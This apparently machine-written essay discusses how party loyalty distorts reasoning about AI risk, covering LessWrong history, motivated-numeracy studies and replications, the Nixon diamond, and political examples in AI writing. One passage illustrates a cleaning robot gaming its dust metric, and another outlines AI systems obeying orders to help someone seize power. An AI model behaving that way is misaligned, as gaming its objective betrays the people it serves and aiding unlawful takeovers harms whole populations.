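# Keeping political causes out of reasoning about AI risk: decoupling, even-handed policy debate and unnecessary political examples

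## The communities that discuss AI risk and their worry about politics

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Much of the early debate about it took place on a few websites. The two most relevant here are LessWrong, a forum about human reasoning, and the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion board of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. People on both sites have long worried that political loyalties would distort the discussion, and over nearly twenty years they have developed norms to prevent this. Those norms are now harder to uphold because political parties, donors and lawmakers have taken up AI.

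### How the communities grew

LessWrong grew out of an effort by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky to teach the reasoning skills he thought AI safety research needed. Around 2001 he started a mailing list on the future of technology, where, according to LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong*, he kept meeting people who could not think in ways he considered obviously rational. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence. He then withdrew to do AI safety research, made less progress than he wanted, and turned to teaching reasoning. In November 2006 he and the economist Robin Hanson became the main writers of a new group blog, Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky's posts there supplied the first material for LessWrong, which opened in early 2009 (February according to LessWrong's own history, early March according to the EA Forum's *LessWrong*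 entry). According to LessWrong's first About page, the site was backed by the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University.

Yudkowsky barred two subjects from LessWrong during its first weeks, until the end of April 2009, according to the site's *Topic that must not be named*. They were artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and the singularity, the runaway technological change that some people expect to follow from it. LessWrong later became a main venue for discussing AI risk, and its moderators now say in their guide for new users that one of Yudkowsky's ulterior motives for the site was to help people think about AI.

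Activity on LessWrong peaked between 2011 and 2013, at over 15,000 page views a day, and then declined. Prominent writers left for their own blogs, including Scott Alexander, who started Slate Star Codex. Others put their time into organisations such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's research nonprofit, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which developed and taught reasoning techniques, mostly offline. A full-time team relaunched the forum in late 2017. The team says on the site's welcome page that its main motive is to make the arrival of powerful AI go well.

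Effective altruism grew up alongside the rationalist community around LessWrong. *How to change a changing world*, a talk from an effective altruism conference in Boston, divides their shared history into three waves, with dates that the speaker admits are a little arbitrary. The first, from about 2005 to 2013, was spent laying out ideas, on blogs and in the Oxford circle around Giving What We Can, a group that encourages charitable giving. (The speaker first heard of effective altruism from a LessWrong post, in 2010 or 2011.) The second brought money and institutions, including the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, the company OpenAI and a safety team at the AI company DeepMind. In the third, events around these communities reached national and international scale, with the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, the launch of ChatGPT, open letters on AI safety, and government summits and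 safety institutes. The speaker worries about this last stage because people who shape AI regulation badly can do harm on a very large scale, whereas a start-up that fails just goes out of business.

*The soul of EA is in trouble* describes former effective altruists who have gone further and now call themselves only "people working on AI safety". They are building political alliances too large for a niche philosophy to hold together. Advocacy groups have also appeared. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) reports that his group ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little more than a year, and that 112 of them supported its campaign on extinction risk and binding regulation. These are the group's own figures, but they give some idea of how much has changed since 2007, when Yudkowsky wrote the essay from which the slogan "politics is the mind-killer"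 comes. At that time, a political quarrel among these people could at worst disrupt their online discussions.

### Claims that no experiment has settled

The size of the risk from AI depends on how capable AI systems become and how fast, whether they will pursue aims their makers did not intend, and whether people could notice and correct this in time. No experiment has settled these questions, because they concern systems more capable than any that exist. The decisive test of whether people could keep control of such a system would be to build one. Until then, people have to argue from theory, analogy, trends and experiments with present systems.

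An early dispute shows the difficulty. In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether generally intelligent AIs could improve their own capabilities very quickly. They debated it again in person in 2011, and Yudkowsky wrote a technical report on it in 2013. The book that collects all this material is more than 700 pages long. Neither man had a system on which he could test his view. Researchers now have a good deal of evidence about the systems that companies have built since, but they still have to use judgement to draw conclusions from it about far more capable ones.

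*Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* (2026) argues that bias has more influence where direct evidence is scarce, including in forecasts of AI's effects. It adds that laboratory measurements probably understate the problem, because confirmation bias (the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes) can enter at several stages of a long chain of thought and compound. The paper argues for this compounding but does not measure it. The claim about scarce evidence is hard to dispute, because forecasters get so little feedback. An engineer whose loyalties distort her calculations will see the error when the bridge sags, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe may get no correction, or get it too late to use.

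### What "political" means

For these norms, a topic or example is political when organised camps contest it and people feel loyal to those camps. A topic can concern government without being political in this sense. Which agency should receive reports of AI accidents is a question about government, but if no party has a position on it, people can change their minds without betraying their side. The fall of Louis XVI also concerned government, but few readers today will feel that a discussion of it attacks their side.

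People also show camp loyalty in disputes that don't involve government. Bensinger (2014), in *Politics is hard mode*, quotes the writer Miri Mogilevsky on a quarrel among psychologists over studies that had failed to replicate. She observed that people took sides and then grew angry with one another because of the sides, not because of anything the others thought or did. Those sides may not have been organised enough to count as camps, but the behaviour was the same. Yudkowsky replied in the same discussion that "national politics as seen on TV" would often have been a more precise phrase for what he meant.

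LessWrong's pages give no settled definition of politics. The *Politics* page, last updated in January 2017, is a placeholder. *Mind-killer*, a community-written entry on topics that tend to produce extremely biased discussion, attributes the problem to force, since people physically fight over political matters or the state imposes the outcome. This may explain why political disputes become heated, but it is too broad as a definition. It would cover every proposed law, including a dull one on which the parties agree, and any rule based on it would cover all AI regulation.

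Defining the term by loyalty is narrower, but somebody still has to judge whether camps have formed. Bensinger points out that such judgements are partisan too, because people tend to see the status quo as neutral and objections to it as political. His example is a set of anonymised stories from women, posted on LessWrong, several about being attacked or made to feel unsafe. Banning the stories as "gender, therefore political" might have led members to think they could not mention a harmful habit at their own meet-ups. Whether a topic is political can also change. For years there was no party line on how strictly to regulate AI, but the American campaigns of 2026 have made it much harder to treat the question as non-partisan.

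### Arguments as soldiers

Yudkowsky (2007) gave the standard statement of the fear behind these norms in *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, where he wrote that in politics "arguments are soldiers". Once people know which side they are on, they feel bound to support every argument for it and attack every argument that seems to favour the other side, because doing otherwise feels like stabbing their own troops in the back. He thought that people who weigh evidence calmly in their work as scientists can stop doing so as soon as an issue has a "Blue" and a "Green" position. The colours recall another of his pieces, a fable described in LessWrong's *Article summaries*, in which an underground society has split into one faction that believes the sky is blue and another that believes it is green. Its members cannot see the sky to check, and people arguing about AI systems that do not exist yet are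 in roughly the same position.

Suppose a researcher believes that advanced AI may well escape human control, but also thinks that one much-quoted experiment supporting this view was badly designed. These opinions are compatible, since a true conclusion can attract bad arguments, and colleagues who share the conclusion should be glad to hear which ones to drop. Under the soldier rule, however, criticizing the experiment counts as disloyalty. The researcher keeps quiet, or comes to feel that the experiment was not so bad after all, and people continue to use the weak argument.

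When people endorse every argument for their side, outsiders also lose a way to judge those arguments, because an endorsement shows only which side someone is on. A lawmaker who hears fifty experts praise a study learns no more than if one had praised it. And because both camps do this, each can see the other defending nonsense and takes it as further proof of bad faith.

Yudkowsky gave an evolutionary explanation. He supposed that being on the losing side of a political argument could get a person killed in ancestral times, and that people today still bring the instincts from that time to disputes about issues like the minimum wage. He presented this as obvious and cited no studies. People might treat arguments as soldiers for other reasons, such as wanting to keep their friends, so that claim doesn't depend on his evolutionary explanation. He called politics an important domain to which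 individuals should apply their rationality, but a terrible one in which to learn it.

When this happens to AI risk, the result is political capture, in which people accept or reject claims about AI because of the camp the claims help. Agreeing with a party doesn't prove capture, since a person may share its view of AI for good reasons, and a captured belief may still be true. A view is captured if its holder would find reasons to change it were the parties to swap positions overnight, even though the evidence about AI had stayed the same. People who dismiss AI risk because they dislike the camp that worries about it are as captured as people who believe in it because their own camp does.

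### Where capture happens

Capture can happen within one person's reasoning. A reader opens a paper on dangerous AI capabilities, notices which party it would embarrass, and starts looking for flaws or excuses. No moderator sees this happen, so only the reader's own habits of thought can help.

Even when most of a forum's members reason tolerably well, its conversation can go wrong because of who turns up and what they choose to talk about. LessWrong's entry on mind-killers predicted that politically motivated people would come to the site to recruit. Alexander worried that political topics would draw too much attention. In a reply to Bensinger, he gave the median page views for posts on his own blog in 2014, by topic. Posts about politics had a median somewhere in the 3,000s, about the same as posts about rationality. The median was 8,000 for posts about race and gender, and 16,000 for posts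 he had tagged as things he would regret writing, which were mostly angry political ones. These figures cover one blog and don't measure how well anyone reasoned, but they suggest how quickly the angriest political subjects could crowd out the rest. Alexander thought LessWrong would be doomed once it relaxed its taboo on politics.

Political causes can also hurt a movement's public image by distorting how outsiders think about the risk. *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* imagines an astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50% chance of hitting Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute, but she also posts prolifically about zoning reform. Even if her views on zoning are correct and her own reasoning is sound, her audience begins to wonder how real the asteroid is and groups it with other political causes.

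A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Alexander defended the slogan "politics is the mind-killer" because it kept the forum's conversation on other things. Mogilevsky objected that the advice leaves people to reason about politics alone, without the companions best able to catch their mistakes. Bensinger worried about outsiders, who often encountered the phrase as a sneer in a comment thread and concluded that the community was arrogant. In 2014 he saw little danger that LessWrong would become too fond of politics and considerable danger that it would put off people skilled at handling political conflict. They disagreed partly because they were trying to protect different things. Silence about party politics may similarly protect a movement's image without making its members' private reasoning any less partisan.

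Three norms have come out of this worry. Under the first, writers avoid examples from current political conflict when a neutral one would make the same point. Under the second, people who argue about a policy admit that their own proposal has drawbacks and that the other side's has benefits. Under the third, called decoupling, a speaker can ask others to judge whether a claim is true apart from its associations, who said it and how it might be used. *How to change a changing world* lists readiness to judge claims this way among the traits the first wave needed.

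## Does politics make people reason worse?

All three norms assume that people who reason well about other things reason worse about politics. If this is false, a writer who avoids political examples gives up vivid material needlessly, and a forum that discourages political talk loses useful conversations. Psychologists have tested the assumption many times, mostly by asking people to interpret data on topics such as gun control. They have found fairly good evidence that people make mistakes in favour of their own side. The evidence is much weaker for the more famous claim that the cleverest people are the most partisan reasoners.

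### Instinct or identity

In *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, Yudkowsky blames poor reasoning about politics on instincts left over from ancestral politics. If he was right, a live contest for power should trigger those instincts in almost everybody, but a quarrel about a long-dead king should be fairly safe, since nobody can gain or lose by it now.

In *Keep Your Identity Small*, the programmer and investor Paul Graham (2009) argued that people stop arguing productively about a belief once it has become part of who they are. He had noticed that forum threads about religion turn into fights and threads about baking don't. He rejected the explanation that religious and political questions have no definite answers, because some political questions do, such as how much a policy will cost, and people argue about those just as badly. On his account, a discussion of a battle goes wrong if it includes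 citizens of the countries that fought it, but a discussion of a Bronze Age battle doesn't, because nobody today knows which side to be on. Programmers can fight over programming languages for the same reason, and some people can't safely discuss whether Ford or Chevrolet makes the better pickup truck.

Both explanations fit an ordinary party quarrel, but they lead to different predictions in other cases. If a woman with no attachment to any party joins an argument about taxes, Graham would expect her to reason as calmly as she does about baking, while Yudkowsky's account suggests that the fight itself could lead her to take a side. Yudkowsky's account has more trouble explaining why programmers quarrel over programming languages, unless the old instincts respond to any team at all, in which case the two explanations are nearly the same. Yudkowsky told writers which subjects to avoid, while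 Graham told people to give themselves fewer labels. Graham's advice is less comfortable for someone who calls herself a rationalist or an effective altruist, because that label could distort her thinking even if party politics never came up.

Neither man tested his explanation. Graham's is hard to disprove, because whenever a discussion goes badly, someone can say afterwards that a person's identity must have been involved. To avoid this, researchers have to measure people's identities separately and then check whether they predict the mistakes.

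Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues explained politically biased reasoning by group identity, without relying on ancestral history. An ordinary citizen loses almost nothing by being wrong about climate change, because her vote and her purchases are too small to affect the climate. If she disagrees with her friends about it, she may lose their trust, and perhaps work as well. It can therefore be sensible for her to believe what her group believes, even though everyone is worse off when all groups do this. Kahan and his colleagues thought that few facts ever become signs of group membership; Americans don't divide by party, for example, over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

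Their account predicts, surprisingly, that the best reasoners in opposing groups will disagree the most, because they are the most skilled at using reasoning to stay in good standing with their own group.

### The skin-cream experiment

Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested this prediction on 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013. (Some later papers cite the study as 2013, when a first version circulated.) Participants answered questions about their politics and took a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. They also read about an invented study and saw its results in a two-by-two table. Some were told that the study tested a new cream for skin rashes, and others that it compared cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. Participants then had to say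 which conclusion the results supported.

Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, give the numbers in the table. This is one of the gun-control versions:

| | Cities where crime went up | Cities where crime went down |
|---|---|---|
| Banned concealed handguns | 223 | 75 |
| No ban | 107 | 21 |

The correct way to read the table is to compare proportions. Crime went up in 223 of the 298 cities with a ban, or about 75%, and in 107 of the 128 cities without one, or about 84%. According to this table, then, crime rose less often where there was a ban. A hasty reader could wrongly conclude that bans raise crime in two ways. One is to look only at the top row, where crime went up in 223 cities and down in 75, and ignore the cities without a ban, which show how often crime rises anyway. The other is to compare the 223 and 107 in the first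 column without noticing that the study covered more than twice as many cities with a ban as without one.

The researchers made a second version of the table by swapping the column headings but not the numbers. Crime now went down in 75% of the cities with a ban and 84% of those without one. Comparing these rates made the ban look harmful, but both shortcuts made it look helpful. The researchers did the same with the skin cream table. Every participant therefore faced the same arithmetic and the same misleading shortcuts, and only the subject and whether the right answer would please them varied.

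Overall, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than chance. Numeracy helped a good deal on the skin-cream problem. Even in the top half of the numeracy scores, only 48% answered correctly, but in roughly the top tenth 75% did, and left-leaning and right-leaning participants did equally well. On the gun-control problem, only 57% of that top tenth answered correctly.

Kahan and colleagues then used a statistical model to compare partisans who had answered seven of the nine numeracy questions correctly with partisans who had answered three. The less numerate were 25 percentage points more likely to read the gun-control table correctly when the right answer suited their politics than when it didn't. Among the more numerate, the gap was 45 points. Numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited people's politics. A more numerate conservative was 21 points more likely than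 a less numerate one to read the table correctly when it showed the ban raising crime, but only 3 points more likely when it showed the ban lowering crime. For liberals, the difference was 32 points when the table showed the ban lowering crime and 11 points when it showed the ban raising crime.

Kahan and colleagues explained this by selective effort. A numerate conservative who uses the shortcut on the table above concludes that bans raise crime, which he already thought, so he stops there. A numerate liberal gets the same first impression, dislikes it, does the division and finds the mistake. If the headings are swapped, the liberal stops early and the conservative does the division. Less numerate partisans may dislike a first impression just as much, but they are less able to find out what is wrong with it. The researchers did not think that people had simply ticked their party's answer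 without reading the table, because then the less numerate would have done as well as the others whenever the right answer suited them.

This explanation is neat, and worrying for forums full of mathematically trained people, but the evidence for it was never very precise. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points, plus or minus 16, so the true difference could have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

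### What happened when others repeated it

Other psychologists soon tried to repeat the result, and most of them could not. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson, Andersson and colleagues, 2021) was one of the largest attempts. Researchers preregister a study by committing to their predictions and analysis in advance, so that they can't search the data afterwards for a pattern they like. According to Yu and Opfer, this replication had 3,000 participants and showed no general tendency for political outlook to matter more as numeracy rose. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, count its result as mixed. Apart from their own study, they list one independent team, in Australia, that reproduced the original finding, six that failed to, and three with mixed results, including this one.

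Failing to find that numerate people are more partisan doesn't show that people aren't partisan. *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (Ballarini and Sloman, 2017), one of the failed replications, found that people did read the data in a politically convenient way, but that numerate people were no worse than others.

Kahan and Peters replied that many of the early failed replications used convenience samples, made up of whoever was easy to recruit, which may not reflect how ordinary partisans differ in numeracy and politics. To address this, Stagnaro and colleagues tested 2,355 people in January 2022 from AmeriSpeak, a panel recruited by random sampling to represent the American population. One of the original authors had confirmed beforehand that such a sample would be representative enough. The study kept the numbers from the original table but divided participants among five subjects: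 gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes.

Their participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their political identity. More numerate people did better overall, and their advantage was the same whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the original subject, the gap was larger among less numerate people, the reverse of the original pattern. People below the median in numeracy were 19 points more likely to be right when the answer suited them, while those above it were only 2 points more likely, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant either, so it doesn't show that numeracy reduces partisan bias. Only the tax question showed anything like the original pattern, and that result could also easily have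 been chance.

This result deserves more weight than the original because of the size of its sample and the trouble the researchers took to meet the objection. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophical paper about Kahan's theory, more cautiously calls the science "hardly settled". But anyone who tells a forum that intelligence makes people more partisan is relying on one experiment whose result most other teams have been unable to replicate.

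Studies don't always find partisan misreading either. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues gave 1,114 people similar problems about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Although these subjects bitterly divided Americans during the pandemic, Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on every version. This is evidence against the view that a political subject is enough by itself to make people reason worse.

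There is also little reason to think only one party is at fault. Guay and Johnston (2022), whose study Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues later re-examined, found little evidence that conservatives are more prone than liberals to politically motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence by whether its conclusion suits one's political group.

### Loyalty or expectation?

A conservative and a liberal who misread the table in opposite directions may simply have expected different results, even though each appears to be protecting his side. Somebody who has read for years that gun bans don't reduce crime will be surprised by a table in which they do, and it is reasonable to check surprising results more carefully than expected ones. A chemist who gets an impossible reading looks for a fault in the instrument for the same reason.

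Honest people can still disagree after seeing the same evidence. Suppose two people read a study reporting that a ban works, and they agree that this result is four times as likely if the ban works as if it doesn't. The first person thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance the ban worked, which is odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' theorem, she should multiply those odds by four, which brings her to even odds, or 50%. The second person started at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, so he moves to 16 to 1, or about 94%. Both have updated correctly, but an observer who saw only their final opinions might wrongly conclude that one of them had resisted the evidence.

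The table problem is a little different because participants had to say what the data showed, not what they believed about guns, so a wrong answer was a mistake whatever they had expected. Their expectations could still have caused the mistake by making the shortcut's answer seem too plausible to check. The original experiment provides slight evidence for this. Participants of average numeracy and middling politics were 26 points more likely to be right when the table showed that the ban raised crime. Kahan and colleagues hadn't predicted this, and suggested that many people across the political spectrum expected a ban to be useless.

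A study can separate the effects of loyalty and expectation in several ways. Researchers can ask people beforehand what they think the facts are, then compare participants who share a party but hold different factual beliefs. They can look for the same pattern on a subject where no group's standing is at stake, since loyalty shouldn't matter there but expectation still could. They can also randomly vary which party participants are told supports a claim, while keeping the evidence the same.

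Stagnaro and colleagues used the first method. People were 6 points more likely to be right when the correct answer matched their prior beliefs. But controlling for these beliefs only reduced the effect of political identity from 9.3 points to 8.1. In this sample, loyalty to a side seems to have had an effect that prior beliefs did not explain. The correction may be incomplete, since a few survey questions can't capture everything a person expects about gun control. It could also remove some of the effect of loyalty itself, because many people formed their beliefs about gun control by listening to their own side.

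Yu and Opfer reached a different answer with 1,000 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. In their planned analysis, they sorted participants by politics and did not find that numeracy made people more partisan. In an unplanned analysis, they sorted participants by their prior opinion about the skin cream or the gun ban, and found that numeracy helped people more when the data agreed with what they already thought. This happened for the cream as well, though no party had a position on it. Most participants had some opinion about this fictional cream, and 57% leaned towards thinking it would make rashes worse.

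The skin-cream result is hard to explain by political loyalty. The original experiment may have detected the effect of people's expectations, with politics serving as a proxy for them. But the analysis was exploratory, and the sample was poorly suited to the question. More than half the participants were Democrats, and participants' politics were only weakly related to their views on gun control, so an effect of political identity would have been hard to detect. Stagnaro and colleagues used a larger and better sample and found that both expectations and political identity mattered.

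If people misread evidence mainly out of party loyalty, a writer can help by choosing examples in which no party has a stake. Such examples will help much less if people misread evidence mainly because it contradicts what they expect. In that case, arguments about AI will suffer even among people with no party loyalty, because those who have spent ten years expecting AI to cause a catastrophe, or expecting it not to, bring strong expectations to every new experiment.

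### Intelligence and myside bias

The psychologist Keith Stanovich, whose work on "cognitive decoupling" gave the third norm its name, has studied myside bias, a broader fault that covers both causes. It is the tendency to produce, test and judge evidence in a way that favours one's own opinions and attitudes. It need not involve politics. For example, a smoker who finds the evidence on second-hand smoke weaker than a non-smoker does may be showing myside bias.

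Most reasoning errors in Stanovich's research become rarer as intelligence rises, but he and his colleagues found that myside bias, the tendency to favour one's own opinions, is almost unrelated to intelligence. Intelligence still helps in a dispute, since a clever person is better at seeing through a misleading statistic. However, a high score on a reasoning test is a poor guide to how fairly someone will treat the other side.

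The finding fits well with the survey of 2,355 Americans, in which more numerate people read more tables correctly, but the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome answers was equally wide at all levels of numeracy. It conflicts with the original experiment by Kahan and colleagues, in which the gap grew with numeracy. It also doesn't support the hope that a community can eliminate partisanship by recruiting clever members.

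Some later work reports slightly better results for numerate people. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024), participants judged two invented studies with opposite results. They again showed motivated reasoning, but the more numerate participants treated the two studies more alike. The data were too weak to show whether numeracy also reduced the influence of people's own opinions on climate change.

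### How much of the premise survives

The central part of the premise holds up, but the effect is modest. People are somewhat more likely to misread evidence when the correct reading would embarrass their side. The best estimate, from Stagnaro and colleagues, is a difference of about nine percentage points on a hard problem. That is much less than the image of scientists turning into "slogan-chanting zombies" implies, but it is enough to matter in a long argument where people must judge dozens of pieces of evidence. The Covid experiment suggests that the effect may not appear at all on some heated subjects.

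These experiments don't particularly support Yudkowsky's evolutionary explanation, because they could not distinguish inherited instincts from other sources of loyalty. A writer who leaves out a needless jab at Republicans avoids provoking readers, whatever the source of their loyalty.

The experiments were also quite unlike a forum. Participants spent a few minutes alone on a question that had a correct answer. Members of LessWrong might be more partisan because they argue in front of people whose respect they want, or less partisan because they have days to think and critics to correct them. None of the experiments described here recruited members of these communities or asked about AI, so applying their results to either takes some guesswork.

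The failed replications matter most for the choice of remedy. Kahan and colleagues argued that teaching people to reason would not end political conflict over facts, since the best reasoners were the most divided. They wanted instead to stop factual questions from becoming signs of group loyalty. They accepted that some habits of mind might protect against motivated reasoning, but thought these were rare and distinct from numeracy.

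The case against relying on education is weaker now. In the later and better study, skill with numbers helped people even when the answer was unwelcome, which is encouraging for a website founded to teach reasoning. But greater skill did not narrow the gap in performance between welcome and unwelcome answers, so there is still a reason to keep party loyalties out of a technical question where possible, even among very good reasoners.

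## Examples that bring in politics without need

The cheapest way to keep party loyalty out of a technical argument is to illustrate the argument with something else. Yudkowsky recommended this in *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, though many people remember only the title. Raemon (2021), in *Avoid Unnecessarily Political Examples*, tried to rescue the advice by reprinting the whole essay under a new name. Raemon, one of LessWrong's moderators, found four claims in it. One is the title itself, and the others tell a writer what to do about it:

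- If the point isn't about politics, don't illustrate it with politics.
- If the point is about politics in general, use an old conflict that readers no longer feel strongly about.
- If the point is about current politics, leave out digs at a whole group, unless the group's guilt is a key part of the point.

Yudkowsky suggested Louis XVI during the French Revolution as an old conflict to use. To illustrate the advice about digs, he imagined a writer discussing attempts to ban evolution from school curricula. He thought the writer should go ahead but shouldn't blame the whole Republican Party, even if the party is at fault, because some readers may be Republicans who think the problem is a few rogues. Taken literally, this would stop a political scientist from reporting that a party had organised such a campaign, so Raemon's exception for key points improves on Yudkowsky's advice.

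Yudkowsky asked people to resist making "good, solid digs" where they could. He wrote that he wasn't telling them to keep the site apolitical, or even to adopt the neutral point of view that Wikipedia requires of its articles.

### The Nixon diamond

Yudkowsky's main example was a standard AI problem, now known as the Nixon diamond. In his wording, all Quakers are pacifists, all Republicans are not pacifists, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. The problem is to decide whether Nixon is a pacifist. Yudkowsky asked what on earth the example was for, unless somebody wanted to distract readers from the logic and make Republicans feel unwelcome in AI courses.

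The problem comes from non-monotonic logic, which studies conclusions that people may have to withdraw when they learn more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives an example in which we conclude that Tweety flies because she is a bird, then withdraw that conclusion when we learn she is a penguin. In ordinary deductive logic, an extra premise never removes a conclusion.

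Yudkowsky's wording spoils the puzzle, because if *all* Quakers are pacifists and *no* Republicans are, nobody can be both and the premises simply contradict one another. The puzzle needs the word "typically", which Reiter and Criscuolo (1980), in *Some Representational Issues in Default Reasoning*, used in what seems to be the earliest version. In the notation of their default logic, the two rules are:

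Quaker(x) : Pacifist(x) / Pacifist(x)

Republican(x) : not-Pacifist(x) / not-Pacifist(x)

The condition comes before the colon and the conclusion after the slash. The part in between must be consistent with everything believed so far. So the first rule lets someone who believes that x is a Quaker conclude that x is a pacifist, unless something they already believe rules this out.

The two facts about Nixon don't contradict his being a pacifist, so the first rule applies and we add that he is one. We then can't use the second rule, because its conclusion, that he is not a pacifist, contradicts what we just added. If we had started with the second rule, we would have concluded that he is not a pacifist and been unable to use the first. The rules therefore lead to two sets of beliefs, each consistent in itself, and the logic gives no reason to prefer either.

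Horty (2002), in *Skepticism and floating conclusions*, describes the main ways to respond. A credulous reasoner may choose either of the two sets of conclusions and reason from it. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what appears in both, that Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican, and leaves open whether he is a pacifist. Reiter and Criscuolo also preferred to assume nothing about his pacifism.

None of this depends on Quakers, Republicans or war. An invented example about cafés has the same structure:

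| | Political version | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| First rule | Quakers are typically pacifists | Cafés on the harbour typically open on Mondays |
| Second rule | Republicans are typically not pacifists | Family-run cafés typically do not open on Mondays |
| Facts | Nixon is a Quaker and a Republican | The Anchor is a family-run café on the harbour |
| Question | Is Nixon a pacifist? | Does the Anchor open on Mondays? |

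The Anchor opens on Mondays if we apply the harbour rule first, but not if we apply the family rule first. A student can work through both orders, see that the rules don't settle which answer is right, and decide whether to guess or phone the café.

The replacement has to keep the two rules tied. Tweety would not work, because every penguin is a bird and the more specific rule about penguins therefore overrides the one about birds. Reiter and Criscuolo give a pair of rules that seems suitable but also fails. Full-time students typically have no job and adults typically have one, but most people told that John is both would assume that he has no job. The café example keeps the tie because neither group of cafés contains the other and neither rule seems more trustworthy.

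Logicians have also done without Nixon on harder problems. In one extension of the diamond, Nixon is a dove if he takes after the Quakers and a hawk if he takes after the Republicans, and both doves and hawks count as politically extreme. Many logicians thought we should conclude that he is extreme, even though the two arguments for it contradict each other. To make them doubt this, Horty used a story about an inheritance instead. A man's dying parents have half a million dollars each. His brother writes that the man will get their mother's money and the brother will get their father's. His sister writes that the man will get their father's money and she will get their mother's. Both siblings are very reliable, and on either account the man inherits half a million, but they can't both be right. Should he put down a large deposit on a yacht? The story is at least as memorable as the Nixon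 version, and readers' opinions of Nixon can't distract them.

Yudkowsky was probably unfair to guess that the author "just couldn't resist" a dig at the other side. The man in the 1980 version is called John, and whoever replaced him with Nixon may just have wanted a real Republican with a Quaker background. Yudkowsky also gave no evidence that the example had ever put a Republican off AI. But an example can distract readers even if its author meant no harm, and in this case the politics added nothing to the logic.

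### A test of necessity

To test whether any political example needs its politics, a writer can first state the point in a sentence that doesn't mention the example. The writer can then replace the parties, politicians or causes with things nobody feels loyal to, keeping the relations between them the same. If the example still supports the sentence, the politics was unnecessary. Otherwise the politics is part of the point, and the writer should keep it but cut any digs.

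A misspecified objective is a goal that engineers have given an AI system in a form that lets the system score well without doing what they wanted. A writer might illustrate this with a news feed, built to maximise the time people spend on it, that learns to show them lies from a named party. The writer could explain the same problem without mentioning a party by describing a cleaning robot that earns a point for every gram of dust it picks up, and that learns to empty its bag onto the floor and start again. The engineers wanted a clean floor but measured dust, so the robot could raise its score without cleaning. Some readers will find the robot too artificial, since news feeds are real products with millions of users. The writer can then keep the news feed, leave out the party, and say that the feed learns to show people whatever makes them angry.

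Research on political bias in language models has to name real parties. Suppose a researcher reports that a model will write a flattering poem about one party's leader but refuses to write one about the other's. Tea and coffee couldn't replace the politicians, because a model that favours tea may still treat the parties equally. Invented parties wouldn't work either, since the model's training data contains nothing about them from which it could have learned a bias. Louis XVI wouldn't help, because a model might be fair about the French Revolution and unfair about next month's election. The researcher can still avoid digs by testing the same requests for both parties, reporting failures whichever side they favour, and not accusing the company's staff of deliberate bias without evidence. If she only wants to explain her method, such as how she checks that the wording of a request didn't cause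 the difference, she can use tea and coffee.

The hardest of these cases is the AI-assisted seizure of power, in which a person or small group uses AI systems to take control of a country unlawfully. The topic is political, but much of it is general. One common argument is that people who seize power have always needed soldiers, police and officials to obey them, and that AI systems could do this work without refusing. Louis XVI is a good example, partly because no modern party needs to defend him. In July 1789, many of the soldiers stationed in Paris sided with the crowd that took the Bastille, and the king could not rely on the rest, whereas regiments of machines might have obeyed him.

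A historical example such as the Bastille isn't enough when the claim concerns a particular government. If a writer thinks that a serving president is likely to attempt this, or that a certain agency's contract would make it easier, the writer should name them, and discussing only the Bastille would be evasive. But writers often name a current leader when their argument would apply to any leader. A writer who argues that courts should be able to inspect military AI systems should still believe the argument after the other party wins the next election. If so, naming today's president only gives his supporters a reason to reject a safeguard they may later want.

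### A speech to conservatives

Speakers who want to win over one political camp have more reason to bring in politics. *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (2025) is the text of a speech the psychologist Geoffrey Miller gave in Washington. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including many Trump administration staff. Miller thinks stopping the reckless development of advanced AI should be "a human issue, not a partisan issue". He also thinks AI safety advocates, most of whom lean left, have ignored potential allies on the right.

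He told the conference that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than all humans, would ruin five things that conservatives care about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with the risk of human extinction, but because many people seem oddly unconcerned by it, he spent most of the speech on what would happen if humanity survived. He said, for example, that permanent unemployment would end the dignity of work and that artificial companions would make human partners seem dull.

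He also described most American AI developers as "liberal Bay Area atheists" who view traditional religion with contempt, and said AI tutors would teach children leftist and globalist values. He compared the spread of AI systems to immigration by people who do not assimilate. He listed Rationalists among the followers of a cult that expects AI to be its god, and ended by calling the people who want to build superintelligence "our political enemies".

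Kaj Sotala, a LessWrong member, replied that he had expected to strongly upvote the post because he liked the idea of appealing to conservatives through their own values. But he objected that much of the speech demonised everyone connected with AI, including people who work on its safety. He argued that anyone Miller convinced would probably discount the people who had done the most work on the problem. Sotala also asked why liberals who heard that conservatives hated AI as a leftist project wouldn't support it for that reason.

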